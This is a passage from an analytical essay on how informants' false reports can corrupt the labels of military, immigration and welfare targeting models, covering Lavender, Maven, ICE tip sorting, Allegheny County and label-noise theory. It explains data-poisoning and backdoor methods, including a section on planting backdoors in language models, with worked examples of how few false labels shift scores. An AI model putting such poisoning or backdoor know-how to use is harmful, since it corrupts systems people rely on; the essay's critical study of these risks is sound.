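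The public also doesn't know how the checkers decided who was affiliated with Hamas. Hearing a man discuss rocket launches on his calls would have been good evidence. But if the checkers looked him up in files that included informants' reports, a false report would have passed the check and made the program look more accurate than it was. The test also covered only people Lavender had marked, so it can't show how many militants the program missed.

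The sources said the program marked police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communication patterns resembled militants'. They said it also mistook people for operatives if they had the same name and nickname as an operative or used a phone that had once belonged to one. These mistakes don't require anyone to have lied, and they could easily account for a 10% error rate. Some of the errors could still come from informants' false labels, but the error rate is not evidence of that.

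### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used a different kind of system in its war with Iran, which began in February 2026. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines information from many sources and helps officers choose targets and plan strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with its help.

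Officials have said little about whether informants' reports go into Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a talk in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, listed radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and "other sources". A similar list by Hudson in Foreign Policy in Focus includes intelligence reports, which could be an officer's notes on meetings with an informant or summaries of phone calls. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* comes closest, naming human intelligence as one of the data feeds that new military technology brings together, but it doesn't say that the technology is Maven.

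Human reports therefore probably reach Maven as inputs, though this is an inference. There is no public evidence that they have been used as labels to train any of its models.

A false tip could be dangerous even if it were only an input to the system. In Azizabad, Mullah Sadeq was already on the target list, so the informants only had to persuade the Americans that he was in a particular house. On a platform like Maven, an officer might see such a tip on a map next to drone footage of armed men arriving at the house. The footage would seem to support the tip, but armed men would also have arrived if the house were hosting a memorial ceremony.

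The worst known American error of the war seems to have had a different cause. On 28 February, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a March New York Times report that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and the targeting data outdated. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting confirmed American responsibility to the Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sources cited by the television station KEYT said the military believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

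Nobody has reported that an informant lied about the school. An outdated label was usually true once, and officers can often correct it by checking again. Semafor notes that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. An informant's lie can be harder to check, since a business directory could not have shown an officer that the fuel trader's competitor wasn't carrying money for insurgents.

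People had also warned the military. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's own target-development platform had displayed alerts to recheck old intelligence and that officials had bypassed them to save time, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In July, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked the defense secretary why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off. Similarly, the fabricator's report on Iraqi weapons stayed in use after a formal notice against him.

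It is less clear how far AI was to blame. Semafor's sources blamed people. According to the article, the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the site in Minab was a fixed target already on a list. O'Connor cites other reports that blamed excessive reliance on AI as well as old intelligence and ignored warnings. Both accounts could be true if the software chose no targets in Minab but helped the military strike so many places at once that nobody rechecked the old entries. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

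Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He also said that AI which merely copied existing military tasks could speed up this error. An informant's lie can become one of these assumptions as easily as an old map can. The strike in Minab is evidence that targeting systems can keep wrong information for years, but it is not evidence that informants are a common source of it.

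### Tips to American immigration officers

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) accepts tips from the public through a web form. Since 2 May 2025, it has used a large language model to help sort them. According to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory of its AI systems, the Palantir software writes a short English summary of each tip, whatever the tip's language, and recommends a category from a fixed list. This lets staff get to tips in urgent categories sooner.

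According to the inventory, the system uses commercial models without further training on the agency's data. A false tip about one restaurant owner therefore can't change how the model treats the next one. The tip is an input, and its main effect is to give officers a reason to look at somebody. This is the clearest of the current cases because the agency has disclosed the fact that rules out label poisoning of this model.

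The model could still make a false tip more convincing. Suppose a woman writes a long, angry tip in Spanish saying that the man who opened a restaurant across the street employs workers without papers and has taken half of her customers. An accurate summary of the accusation might read "Restaurant owner employs unauthorized workers", which leaves out her anger and her stake. Analysts see the summary before they read the details. If the tip isn't in English, they can click a button to translate the full description of the violation, but a busy analyst might not do so. The model might also mention the rivalry in its summary, which would help the analyst. The inventory includes no test results on whether summaries keep such details.

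The recommended category matters for similar reasons. An informant who wants quick action has an incentive to describe something urgent, and a model that has only her text can't easily detect exaggeration. Human readers have this problem too, although experienced staff may recognize someone who writes in every week about the same neighbour.

The department lists the system as "not high-impact". FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) explains that, under the government's rules, a system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Of the department's active AI uses, 51 were in that class. Officials had excluded another 46 that the rules presume to be high-impact, mostly arguing that the technology only supports decisions. Several specialists told FedScoop that the classifications concerned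 them, and the department did not respond to a request for comment.

The department's argument is reasonable for arrests, since an officer presumably needs more than a one-line summary to arrest someone. It is weaker for choosing which of thousands of people to investigate, because someone falsely accused by a rival might well have been left alone if the tip had stayed at the bottom of the list.

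Some spiteful tips to ICE are easy to check. If a woman takes revenge on her former husband by reporting that his visa has expired, officers can look up the visa in a government database. A claim that he belongs to a gang is much harder to check. The inventory does not describe training the tip system on ICE's arrests, but if the agency later trained a model on them, selective labels would be a problem even if the tips were accurate.

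### Benefits and tax

Until 2020, the Dutch tax authority kept a list of people it suspected of fraud, and some entries came from anonymous tips. Staff could consult the list when they handled someone's tax return or benefits, so a tip could cast suspicion on someone who had never committed fraud, and that person could suffer for it. But the list wasn't a trained model, so a false entry about one person would not have raised a stranger's risk score unless engineers also used the list to build or run such a model.

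Anonymous tips were more closely connected to the training labels in Amsterdam. The city developed a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, but dropped it after a trial. It had trained the model on the results of past investigations, some of which had begun with anonymous tips. The investigator's findings, rather than the tip, determined the label. If a man falsely reported his neighbour and the investigator found nothing wrong, the case would have entered the data correctly labelled as an example of an honest claimant, though the neighbour would still have gone through an unpleasant investigation.

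Tips could still have distorted the model by changing whom investigators looked at. Suppose that 10% of single mothers and 10% of other claimants have errors in their claims. Investigators find errors in 10% of the claims they check at random, but in 20% of those they check because of a tip, since some informants know of real errors. If neighbours mostly report single mothers, the investigators' records will show a higher error rate for single mothers than for other claimants. A model trained on those records without data on which investigations began with a tip will associate single motherhood with error, even though the difference comes from whom neighbours report.

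This problem is less serious than having a list of suspects and no cases labelled innocent. Amsterdam's engineers had both kinds of case, and if they also knew how each investigation had started, they could have compared cases that started the same way. If Human Rights Watch is right about the method, Lavender's engineers had only suspects and a large population that nobody had labelled either way.

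### Child protection in Allegheny County

The best-documented case of informants supplying a model's labels is the part of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool that predicted repeat calls to the child-abuse hotline. A call was enough to create the label, even if it didn't convince the person who answered, whereas an informant in Amsterdam had to convince an investigator.

The label correctly recorded that someone had called. The problem was using it as a proxy for danger to the child. Suppose staff decide not to investigate calls about 200 children, 100 of whom have parents in a custody dispute. In each group of 100, 10 children are in danger. Callers report 60 of the children in custody disputes again, because the parents keep accusing each other, but only 20 of the others. A model that learns these rates perfectly will give the first group a score of 60% and the second a score of 20%, although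 children in both groups are equally likely to be in danger.

The tool could also use earlier calls about a family to make its predictions. A father who called repeatedly about his former wife could therefore have raised her family's score. If engineers later retrained the model, his calls could also have become another training example in which families like hers attracted further calls. The effects would have been the same whether he was lying, exaggerating or sincerely frightened for his child.

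Repeat calls can be evidence of real danger, since teachers, doctors and relatives also call more than once when they fear for a child. A county that ignored repeat calls would miss some serious cases. The county's staff also decided whether to investigate, rather than relying on the score alone. Even so, the county dropped the repeat-call model, partly because of custody disputes.

The remaining model predicts whether the county will remove a child from home. A malicious caller has less control over this outcome, because officials and usually a judge must act before a child is removed, but the caller can still start the investigation that leads to removal. If a mother's former husband reports her and investigators find a dirty kitchen and an empty fridge in her home, they may act on what they see, but they will not see his kitchen unless someone reports him too.

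The developers' concern about custody disputes is evidence that interested people can affect a model's labels. It doesn't show how many of the calls were malicious or identify a child whose score was wrong because of such a call.

### What it would take to prove a case

To trace a model's error to an informant's lie, an investigator would have to establish that the informant's report was false, that it became a label in the training data, and that the model then gave somebody the wrong score. Because the model might have made the same mistake without the label, the investigator would also have to remove the label, retrain the model and check whether the mistake went away. In the border town, removing the five false labels would lower the score for men with the competitor's profile from 0.28 to 0.10, back below the threshold.

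No known case comes close to this. At Azizabad, an informant may have lied, but no trained model was involved. Errors have been reported in Lavender, but nobody has published the labels behind those errors or said who supplied the labels. ICE has a model and receives public tips, but says the model doesn't learn from them. Allegheny County had both a model and labels that callers controlled, and could in principle have retrained the model without calls from parents in custody disputes to see whose scores changed.

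The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. Armies keep their training data secret, people on a target list can't ask to see their scores, and an army may record a man it has killed as a militant whether or not he was one. An informant's false label could contribute to many deaths, and no one outside the army would be able to find it. The lack of a proven case is slightly stronger evidence for a hotline or a welfare office, where families can complain and researchers sometimes get the data.

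Old maps, loose definitions and borrowed phones explain most of the publicly known errors well enough, so it would be a mistake to assume that lies caused them. I suspect some labels in military systems came from informants with a stake in the outcome, because armies have so often relied on such people, but the public evidence doesn't show whether there are enough of these labels to change whom a system selects.

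## What false labels do to a trained model

Nobody outside the armies knows how many of their labels came from interested informants, but outsiders can work out how many false labels it would take to change whom a model flags. The number depends mostly on where the false labels fall. Five in one small village can get everyone there flagged, while a hundred scattered at random over 10,000 people would almost never get a whole village flagged.

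### Why random mistakes partly cancel out

Suppose a careless clerk copies the army's records into the training data and gets each label wrong with the same probability, $\eta$, whoever the record is about. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why a training program can often find the best rule anyway. If a rule is wrong about a fraction $R$ of people, it will disagree with the clerk's labels at the rate

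$$(1-\eta)R + \eta(1-R) = \eta + (1-2\eta)R.$$

The term $(1-\eta)R$ covers people whom the rule gets wrong and the clerk got right, and $\eta(1-R)$ covers the reverse. If the clerk gets 20% of labels wrong, a rule with a true error of 5% will disagree with 23% of the labels, and a rule with a true error of 15% will disagree with 29%. Both rates are higher than the true errors, but the better rule still has the lower rate. The gap has shrunk from ten points to six, so the engineers need about 2.8 times as much data to detect it, by Diochnos's formula. The ranking stays the same at any label error rate below one half, a result that goes back to Angluin and Laird in 1988.

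In a district where 50 of 10,000 adults are insurgents, a clerk who gets 1% of labels wrong will mislabel about 100 innocent people as insurgents, twice the number of real ones. Yet in a group whose true rate is 5%, an average of 5.9% will be labeled insurgents, against about 1.5% for the district, so a model trained on these labels can still give that group higher risk scores.

In a small village, the clerk's mistakes may not even out. If 19 of a village's 20 people are innocent, there is about a one-in-six chance that the clerk will label at least one of them an insurgent, and a single such mistake raises the village's rate by five percentage points. Chance errors like these have less effect when there are more records per group, but errors caused by a grudge persist because the person who holds it will keep naming the same people.

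Whether a false label is deliberate affects the harm it does less than one might expect. In a case Diochnos considers, chance decides which labels an adversary may tamper with, and the adversary chooses whether to change each one. As long as one of the candidate rules is exactly right, learning takes no more data than it would with purely random mistakes. But if the adversary also picks the records, a modest number of changes can make the training program settle on a very bad rule. So the fuel trader endangers the model mainly because she chooses whom to name.

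### Five accusations in one village

Suppose the 10,000 records include 20 people from one village, and one of the 20 is an insurgent. The village's rate is 1/20, or 5%. A man with a grudge against the village and some of his friends then falsely accuse five of the other 19. This changes only 0.05% of the labels in the data, but it raises the village's rate to 6/20, or 30%.

The clerk would have to get about 28% of all the labels wrong, or nearly 2,800 of them, to raise the village's expected rate that far by accident. The rate everywhere else would also rise to about 28%, so the village would hardly stand out. The five accusations, by contrast, leave the rest of the district at 0.5%.

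If the model scored people by village alone and the army kept its threshold of 25%, the model would flag all 20 villagers. One is an insurgent, five are the people the informants accused, and 14 are people nobody named. An engineer who looked only at overall accuracy would probably miss this, because the model would still classify 99.3% of people correctly, almost as many as a model that flagged nobody.

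Because the threshold is low, the informants need only five false accusations. They would need ten if the army flagged only people who scored above one half. When a group of innocent people all look alike to the model, the army flags all of them once the share with false labels passes the threshold. At a threshold of 25%, each false label can get nearly four people flagged. An army that lowers its threshold because it fears missing insurgents also gives each informant more influence.

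Engineers can make a model more cautious about small groups, for example by calculating each village's rate as if it had another 100 residents with the district's average rate of 0.5%. The village would then score about 1.3% before the accusations and 5.4% after them. Nobody would cross the threshold, but the village would still score more than ten times the district's average, and an army working down a ranked list would reach it early. The same adjustment would also keep everyone below the threshold in a village where six of the 20 people really were insurgents.

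Removing one label takes even less effort than adding five. If a village elder persuades the officer that the one real insurgent is harmless, that single label change lowers the village's rate from 5% to zero.

### People whom nobody named

The damage can spread beyond the village if the model uses phone contacts. Suppose a teacher in the next valley calls ten people, and four of them are among the five whom the informants falsely accused. A program that scores each person by the average of their contacts' scores would raise hers from 0% to 40%, above the threshold. Her sister has never called anyone in the village, but the teacher is one of her five contacts, so the sister's score rises to 8% when the program repeats the calculation.

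Some real methods work much like this. They link each case to similar ones and spread the known labels along those links to unlabelled cases, which makes them useful when labels are scarce. In *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers*, Franci, Cordy and colleagues (2022) tested how far false labels could spread in this way. They used handwritten digits, photographs of cats and ships, and a collection of texts, and left three-quarters of the training cases unlabelled. They then looked for labels that would each decide the answers for many unlabelled cases, and flipped up to a fifth of the known labels, starting with the most influential.

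At that level the flipped labels made up only about 5% of the training cases. When Franci and colleagues trained new models on the spread-out labels, the error rate rose by a total of from 16% on the digits to 45% on the photographs. The new models picked up the mistakes of the program that had spread the labels, even though they learned in quite different ways. An agency that reuses inferred labels in a second system could therefore carry an informant's lie into it, even if that system's engineers never see the original accusation.

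An informant would probably do less damage than Franci and colleagues' simulated attacker with the same number of lies, because the attacker could see the whole dataset and pick the most harmful labels. But the trader has a personal reason to name a man who sells fuel to half the town, and a false label on someone with so many contacts may have unusually wide influence.

### A limit that no training method can beat

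Better software can't always repair the damage. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, showed that if engineers want a guarantee that a model's error will be below $\varepsilon$, the share of maliciously corrupted examples must be below

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For an error below 5%, that is $0.05/1.05$, or about 4.8%.

A simple case shows where the number comes from. Suppose the army has 1,000 honest records, 50 of which describe people who cross the border every week. The engineers are choosing between a rule that labels all the border crossers insurgents and a rule that labels none of them insurgents. The two rules agree about everyone else. An adversary adds 50 made-up border crossers, each with the opposite of the true label. The engineers now have 100 border crossers, half with each label, and the data would look the same whichever rule was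 true. They can only guess, and a wrong guess misclassifies 5% of the real population. The adversary supplied 50 of the 1,050 records, or 4.8%. Collecting more records doesn't help if the adversary keeps supplying the same share.

Random mistakes in the labels impose no such minimum error. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that engineers can adapt many efficient learning methods to reach any accuracy they like despite them, provided the share of wrong labels stays clearly below one half.

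The bound assumes worst-case conditions. Kearns and Li allow an adversary with unlimited computing power who knows the true rule, the population and everything the training program has done so far. The adversary can invent a person's features as well as the label. The guarantee also has to hold for every possible population, including those that most help the adversary. A model trained on an ordinary dataset might therefore do well with 10% of its labels corrupted. But a share below 4.8% doesn't protect any particular person, because the guarantee concerns average error. The five accusations were 0.05% of the labels, about a hundredth of the limit, and they still led the model to flag a whole village.

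The limits are tighter for a method that learns only from a list of known insurgents. Kearns and Li showed that, for almost any kind of rule, such a method can't guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ unless the share of mistakes on the list is below the same $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, even when the mistakes are random. For checklist rules, which flag anyone who meets every condition in a set chosen from $n$ features, the share of malicious entries must be below $\varepsilon/(n-1)$. With 21 features and a target error of 5%, that limit is 0.25%. The border town's list, with five false names among 50 true ones, is far over it.

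The method that Human Rights Watch connects with Lavender also uses many people without labels, so these limits don't apply to it directly. They are still a good reason to count false labels as a share of the suspects rather than of the whole population, since five false labels look trivial among 10,000 people.

An informant usually can't invent a person, but she can choose which real person gets a false label. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) covers adversaries who can do this. If they can change a share $\eta$ of the labels, the best error that any fixed yes-or-no rule can guarantee is about $2\eta$. Suppose ten people have identical records and five of them are labelled "insurgent". If the adversary has changed five labels, all ten might be innocent or all ten might be insurgents, so five false labels can lead a rule to make ten mistakes. In the village, five false labels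 caused 19 mistakes because the army used a threshold of 25%, whereas Blanc treats flagging an innocent person and missing an insurgent as equally bad.

Blanc also showed that a rule that answers with probabilities can cut the error to about $\eta$. Such a rule would give each of the ten people a 50% chance of being an insurgent, which accurately describes the data. A risk score can express this uncertainty, but the army discards that uncertainty when it applies a threshold and sends soldiers to all ten houses.

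### What happened in experiments

Experiments show more clearly what false labels do to ordinary data. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* estimated how many labels an attacker would have to change to get a chosen answer about one new case. The models were linear, meaning that they score a case by adding up its weighted features. The researchers added many copies of the chosen case with the false answer attached, trained a model, and counted how many of the original labels it got wrong. Changing those labels would make the data fit the false answer. The count is an upper limit on the number needed, because changing fewer labels might also work. The researchers then made the changes, trained a new model on the altered data, and checked whether it gave the false answer.

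| Data | Training records | Labels changed, on average | How often retraining gave the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,404 | 11 (0.8%) | 17% |
| Printed letters | 1,335 | 38 (2.9%) | 55% |
| Essay scores (one of two versions) | 11,678 | 351 (3.0%) | 22% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 2,542 (3.2%) | 33% |
| Review sentiment (one of two versions) | 6,920 | 1,142 (16.5%) | 97% |
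| Loan decisions | 11,200 | 3,548 (31.7%) | 93% |

These are six of the 15 datasets in the study. In one example, changing two labels out of more than a thousand could be enough to make a model classify a handwritten 0 as a 4. But on the datasets where few changes seemed to be enough, the attack usually failed. The altered data allowed for a model that gave the false answer, but training often produced a different one. With the census data, changing extra labels at random lowered the model's overall accuracy without making the false answer more likely.

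Someone with a private grudge is unlikely to supply 2,542 false labels, but far fewer can matter when a model has data that identifies a small group. A linear model of income adds up broad facts that thousands of people share, so a few false labels have little effect among many true ones. The village's score moved because the model could distinguish the village, where only 20 labels counted. Without information about where people lived or whom they called, the effect of the five accusations would be spread over whatever other features the accused had, and might be very small. An army that adds more detailed data to its model may therefore catch more real insurgents, but it also creates more small groups whose scores a few informants can shift.

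In those experiments the attacker could change any label. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, instead simulated separate labellers, most of them honest but imperfect. In one test on handwritten digits, nine honest labellers supplied 1,000 labels each and were wrong about 7.6% of the time. A dishonest labeller supplied up to 49,000 labels, giving each image the label it ranked second most likely so that the false labels were plausible. In another test, the number of dishonest labellers rose from none to nine out of ten. They ran similar tests on another set of digit images.

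Three leading methods for handling wrong labels, all of which ignored who had supplied each label, failed as the number of lies grew. A method that tracked the source of each label held up better, but it also failed once there were enough dishonest labellers. Dishonest labellers were sometimes right by accident, because they submitted their second guess and it was their best guess that was wrong. The trader could also be right by accident if her competitor really were carrying money for the insurgents without her knowing.

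At the upper end of the first test, more than four-fifths of the labels came from the liar, so the failures there aren't surprising. An informant will rarely supply that much of a whole dataset, but a few people can supply a large part of the evidence about suspects. At Guantánamo, statements from eight prisoners appeared in the files of about a third of all the men held. If a model's examples of "insurgent" come from such files, Dawson and Polikar's test is more realistic than it seems.

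A single training example can be enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) retrained the last layer of an image-recognition network to tell dogs from fish. To make it misclassify a particular photograph of a fish, they slightly altered a photograph of a dog so that the network processed it almost as if it were that fish. People could still see that it was a dog, and its label was "dog". After training on this one extra picture, the network called the chosen fish a dog. The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, whether the target was a fish or a dog, and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points on average.

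That perfect record depended on favourable conditions. Shafahi and colleagues knew the network's internal settings, and the layer they retrained had more adjustable weights than there were training pictures, so it could memorise every one. When they retrained a whole network, they needed about 50 altered pictures and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

Like most researchers on targeted attacks, Shafahi and colleagues do not consider the informant's simpler method of adding the target itself to the training data with the wrong label. Yet to illustrate a motive, they describe a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails, which is nearly the fuel trader's situation.

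### Backdoors and the size of the dataset

Another kind of poisoning gives a model a backdoor, a hidden response to some signal that the attacker can produce later. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of an American intelligence research programme, gives the example of a program that detects network intruders. An attacker poisons the training data so that the program ignores any traffic containing a secret pattern. The program works normally in tests because the testers don't know the pattern.

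In 2025 Anthropic and its research partners found that planting a backdoor took about the same number of poisoned documents in larger language models as in smaller ones, even though the larger models had trained on much more text. This suggests that an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data.

The finding can't be used to estimate how many false accusations an army's targeting system can withstand. Those documents taught a language model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase meant for the attacker's use, so hardly any ordinary text contained the phrase and counteracted the training. The falsely accused competitor, however, has features that many innocent people share, and the correct labels on those people bring his score back down.

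Something similar happens in the village, for a simpler reason. A larger dataset protects a group only if it adds correct labels about that group or about people whom the model treats as similar. If the army expanded its database from 10,000 people to ten million without adding anyone from the village, the five lies would fall from 0.05% of the labels to 0.00005%, but the village's rate would still be 6/20.

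### The informant and the laboratory attacker

*A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) sorts attackers by whether they know the training data, the model, both or neither. None of the attacks in the survey worked entirely without such knowledge. Attackers who couldn't see the real model usually built a substitute and practised on it. Unlike these attackers, the trader can't find the most influential labels, calculate how many she needs, or test a lie before she tells it.

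The informant partly makes up for this by naming her target directly and supplying the label herself, but she has less control over the labels than a laboratory attacker. Laboratory attackers can usually flip labels in both directions on any record they choose, while she can only name people the officer could plausibly suspect. She would struggle to clear a known insurgent, and if she named 50 people in a week, the officer would probably stop believing her. A lone informant is therefore unlikely to shift the scores of a large group, which is why the village example needed several people to tell consistent lies.

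Google has reported that spammers tried to poison Gmail's filter by marking large amounts of spam as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to let it through. Like the trader, they supplied labels in their own interest through a channel that was open to them.

But Google has the disputed message itself, and thousands of people with no connection to the spammer may have received the same message and reported it as spam. The officer often has nothing to inspect and no other witnesses. The spammers needed a great many false reports to outnumber those from honest users, but in a village of 20 there may be no honest reports at all.

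The lies of rival informants add up because informants mostly report suspects, whereas a clerk also records some insurgents as innocent, which offsets some of the mistakes in the other direction. If two feuding villages each falsely accuse five people from the other, the rate of recorded suspects rises in both, and the model will rate the whole valley as more dangerous than it is.

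## Why acting on a false label rarely exposes it

An army can discover a false label by acting on it. If soldiers raid the competitor's yard and find only diesel, engineers could add that finding to the training data. But the army learns whether a label is false only for the people it acts on, and sometimes the action destroys the evidence.

The first difficulty is the selective labels problem again. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with the usual example, bail. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court or committed another crime. A model trained on the outcomes therefore learns only from defendants whom judges released.

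An army has the opposite gap, because it learns about the people it raids but not about those it leaves alone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as $Y = ZY^*$, where $Y^*$ is the truth and $Z$ is 1 if somebody observed it and 0 otherwise. An insurgent nobody looked at and an innocent man soldiers searched both get a 0, and their records differ only in $Z$. Much the same error occurred in the Phoenix database when "missing" became "No".

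Engineers can partly correct for the missing data on people who were not searched. If soldiers search one night driver in ten, each searched driver can count as ten in the training data. This fails for any group the soldiers never search, because there is nobody to count more heavily. It also fails if the soldiers chose whom to search using information missing from the data, such as a good tip, because the people they searched will be more likely to be guilty than others with the same record.

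A tip given out of a grudge does less harm of this kind than an accurate one. If the trader's enemies are no more likely to be insurgents than their neighbours, and soldiers label each of them correctly, her lies will add some correctly labelled innocent people to the data. The risk to the model is greater when acting on a tip also determines which label gets recorded.

### A fraud investigation and an air strike

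A welfare investigator who follows up a false tip can clear the claimant, as happened in Amsterdam. The investigator may make mistakes, but the claimant is alive and can dispute them. After an air strike, the accused person, who knew most about the accusation, is dead, and the official who records the result may work for the unit that killed him.

Suppose an agency acts on a group of people, a share $p$ of whom really belong to the class it is looking for. When it acts on an innocent person, it finds this out and records it with probability $d$. Its records will then show that it was right in a share

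$$p + (1-p)(1-d)$$

of cases. Let $p$ be 60%. If a welfare office discovers 90% of its mistakes, its records will show a success rate of 64%, close to the truth. If an army discovers 5% of its mistakes, its records will show 98%.

If the informants get much worse and $p$ falls to 30%, the welfare office's recorded success rate drops to 37%, and somebody will probably ask why. The army's recorded rate drops only to 96.5%, so the army could lose half its real accuracy without noticing. A model trained on the army's records would treat nearly all the new mistakes as confirmed insurgents.

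### How armies have counted the people they killed

These percentages are invented, but some armies seem to have set $d$ low by rule. In October 2015 the news site The Intercept published secret documents about American air strikes. Its *Civil liberties groups call for congressional inquiry into assassination program* (2015) reports that the military labeled unidentified dead people "enemies killed in action" without any evidence that they had fought. PBS's *Whistleblower comes forward with documents* adds that the label stayed unless evidence emerged that the person hadn't been an enemy combatant.

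In a glossary of the documents' terms, Begley (2015) reports that American forces killed 155 people from the air over five months in northeastern Afghanistan. Nineteen were the intended targets, and the military classified the other 136 as enemies killed in action. It reported a 70% success rate by dividing the number of targets hit by the number of operations, although 12% of the people killed were targets.

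Over a longer campaign of 14 months, air strikes killed 35 targets and 219 other people, Common Dreams (2015) reports. The others weren't all civilians; The Intercept's source said they were not all necessarily innocent, according to Fortune's *Drone papers leak* (2015). A Taliban commander's companions may well include bodyguards, but they may also include relatives, such as a brother-in-law. ZNetwork's *The Drone Papers*, a reprint of The Intercept's lead article, reports that the Defense Department replied that it doesn't comment on the details of classified reports.

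Nobody has reported that the military trained a model on these labels. Doing so would teach the model that anyone close to a target when the bomb fell was an enemy, so it would flag people who travel with commanders, including their relatives.

Israeli military intelligence has kept a stricter list, a database of dead Hamas and Islamic Jihad members. The totals leaked to +972, Local Call and the Guardian were 7,330 confirmed dead and 1,570 "probably dead", according to Mediaite's *Leaked IDF Intelligence Reveals ‘Extreme Rate of Slaughter’ of Gaza Civilians*. A source told the three outlets that a specific piece of intelligence supports each confirmed entry, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. Progressive Hub's *83% of those killed in Gaza are civilians per Israel's own data*, a reprint of the +972 article, reports that the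 army confirmed the database exists.

Israeli officials had generally claimed in public that one or two civilians died for every militant. If the 8,900 people in the database are 17% of the dead, the total is about 52,000, and the officials' ratios would imply between 17,000 and 26,000 dead militants. The officials spoke at different times, so the comparison is rough, but they seem to have counted as militants thousands of people whom the army's own intelligence staff couldn't name.

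The 83% could also be wrong. It is too high if the army killed many fighters without identifying them, because everyone outside the database is counted as a civilian. It could also be too low, because the intelligence attached to a name seems to establish that the man is dead, not that he was a militant. If the army had wrongly listed the fuel trader's competitor as an operative, with or without a program like Lavender, proof of his death would move him to "confirmed" without correcting the mistake.

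### Colombia's "false positives"

In Colombia, soldiers deliberately killed civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call the victims "false positives", which matches the statistical term except that the soldiers usually knew the label was false when they wrote it.

After Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002, the army began to reward units with money, holidays and promotions for killing guerrillas. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) describes a secret directive of November 2005 that set out payments for killings, captures, weapons and information. In principle the rewards were for outside informants, but the directive didn't exclude soldiers, and some received them. It put no limit on the number of rewards for low-ranking guerrillas and didn't require a superior to authorise the operation beforehand. Because intelligence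 gathered afterwards could justify a killing, an informant's statement could supply the reason for a death that had already happened.

Soldiers lured or abducted men, shot them and put weapons on the bodies. They sometimes staged the bodies carelessly. Photographs published in Semana showed one victim with his boots on the wrong feet and another with an ammunition magazine inside his boot, which would have been very uncomfortable in combat. This evidence was available from the first day, but the people who reported the results had no reason to point it out.

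In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues use, a commander's superiors see

$$\hat{q}_T = q_T + \alpha q_F,$$

where $q_T$ measures real guerrillas killed and $q_F$ civilians killed, both on a logarithmic scale. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is how easily soldiers can pass off a civilian as a guerrilla. Stronger rewards increase both kinds of killing, and weaker courts, which raise $\alpha$, should make the increase in false positives larger.

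To test this, they followed 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. They took their data on killings from a Jesuit organisation that had collected press articles and reports from local clergy, because official figures came from the institutions under suspicion. Before 2003 there were 0.010 false-positive incidents per municipality per year, or about nine a year in total. From 2003 to 2008 the rate was 0.132, or about 118 incidents a year. After a scandal over the murder of 22 men from Soacha, the government ended the rewards, and the rate fell to 0.007. The rate of incidents in which the army killed real rebels rose only slightly during the reward years, from 0.41 to 0.44.

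False positives rose more where colonels, who needed results to become generals, commanded more of the brigades, and where courts were weaker. Acemoglu and colleagues measured the courts' weakness by the share of complaints about public servants that concerned judicial officials. They estimate that false positives would have been about 6.5% lower if generals had commanded every brigade, and about 10% lower if every municipality's courts had matched the best. Killings of real rebels did not rise more where courts were weak, which is hard to explain if the dead civilians were accidental victims of harder fighting.

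Acemoglu and colleagues say that the estimates are not causal, since something else could have changed in the same places and years. The estimates also don't measure the effect of removing the rewards themselves, which the timing suggests was much larger. One brigade's experience suggests what an honest check could do. A new general investigated its unusually high number of reported kills and dismissed a colonel who later confessed to 57 false positives. Reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60.

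The country's peace tribunal, known by its Spanish initials as the JEP, has since checked some of the army's labels. JEP (2025) reviewed 796 deaths that 19 units on the Caribbean coast had reported as combat results between 2002 and 2008, a sample it calls representative, and found that 604 of them, about 76%, were unlawful. A few of the 604 may have had the right label, because shooting a captured guerrilla is also unlawful. Units elsewhere may also have reported more honestly. Even so, a model trained on these units' records of "guerrillas killed in combat" would have learnt mostly from cases of murdered civilians.

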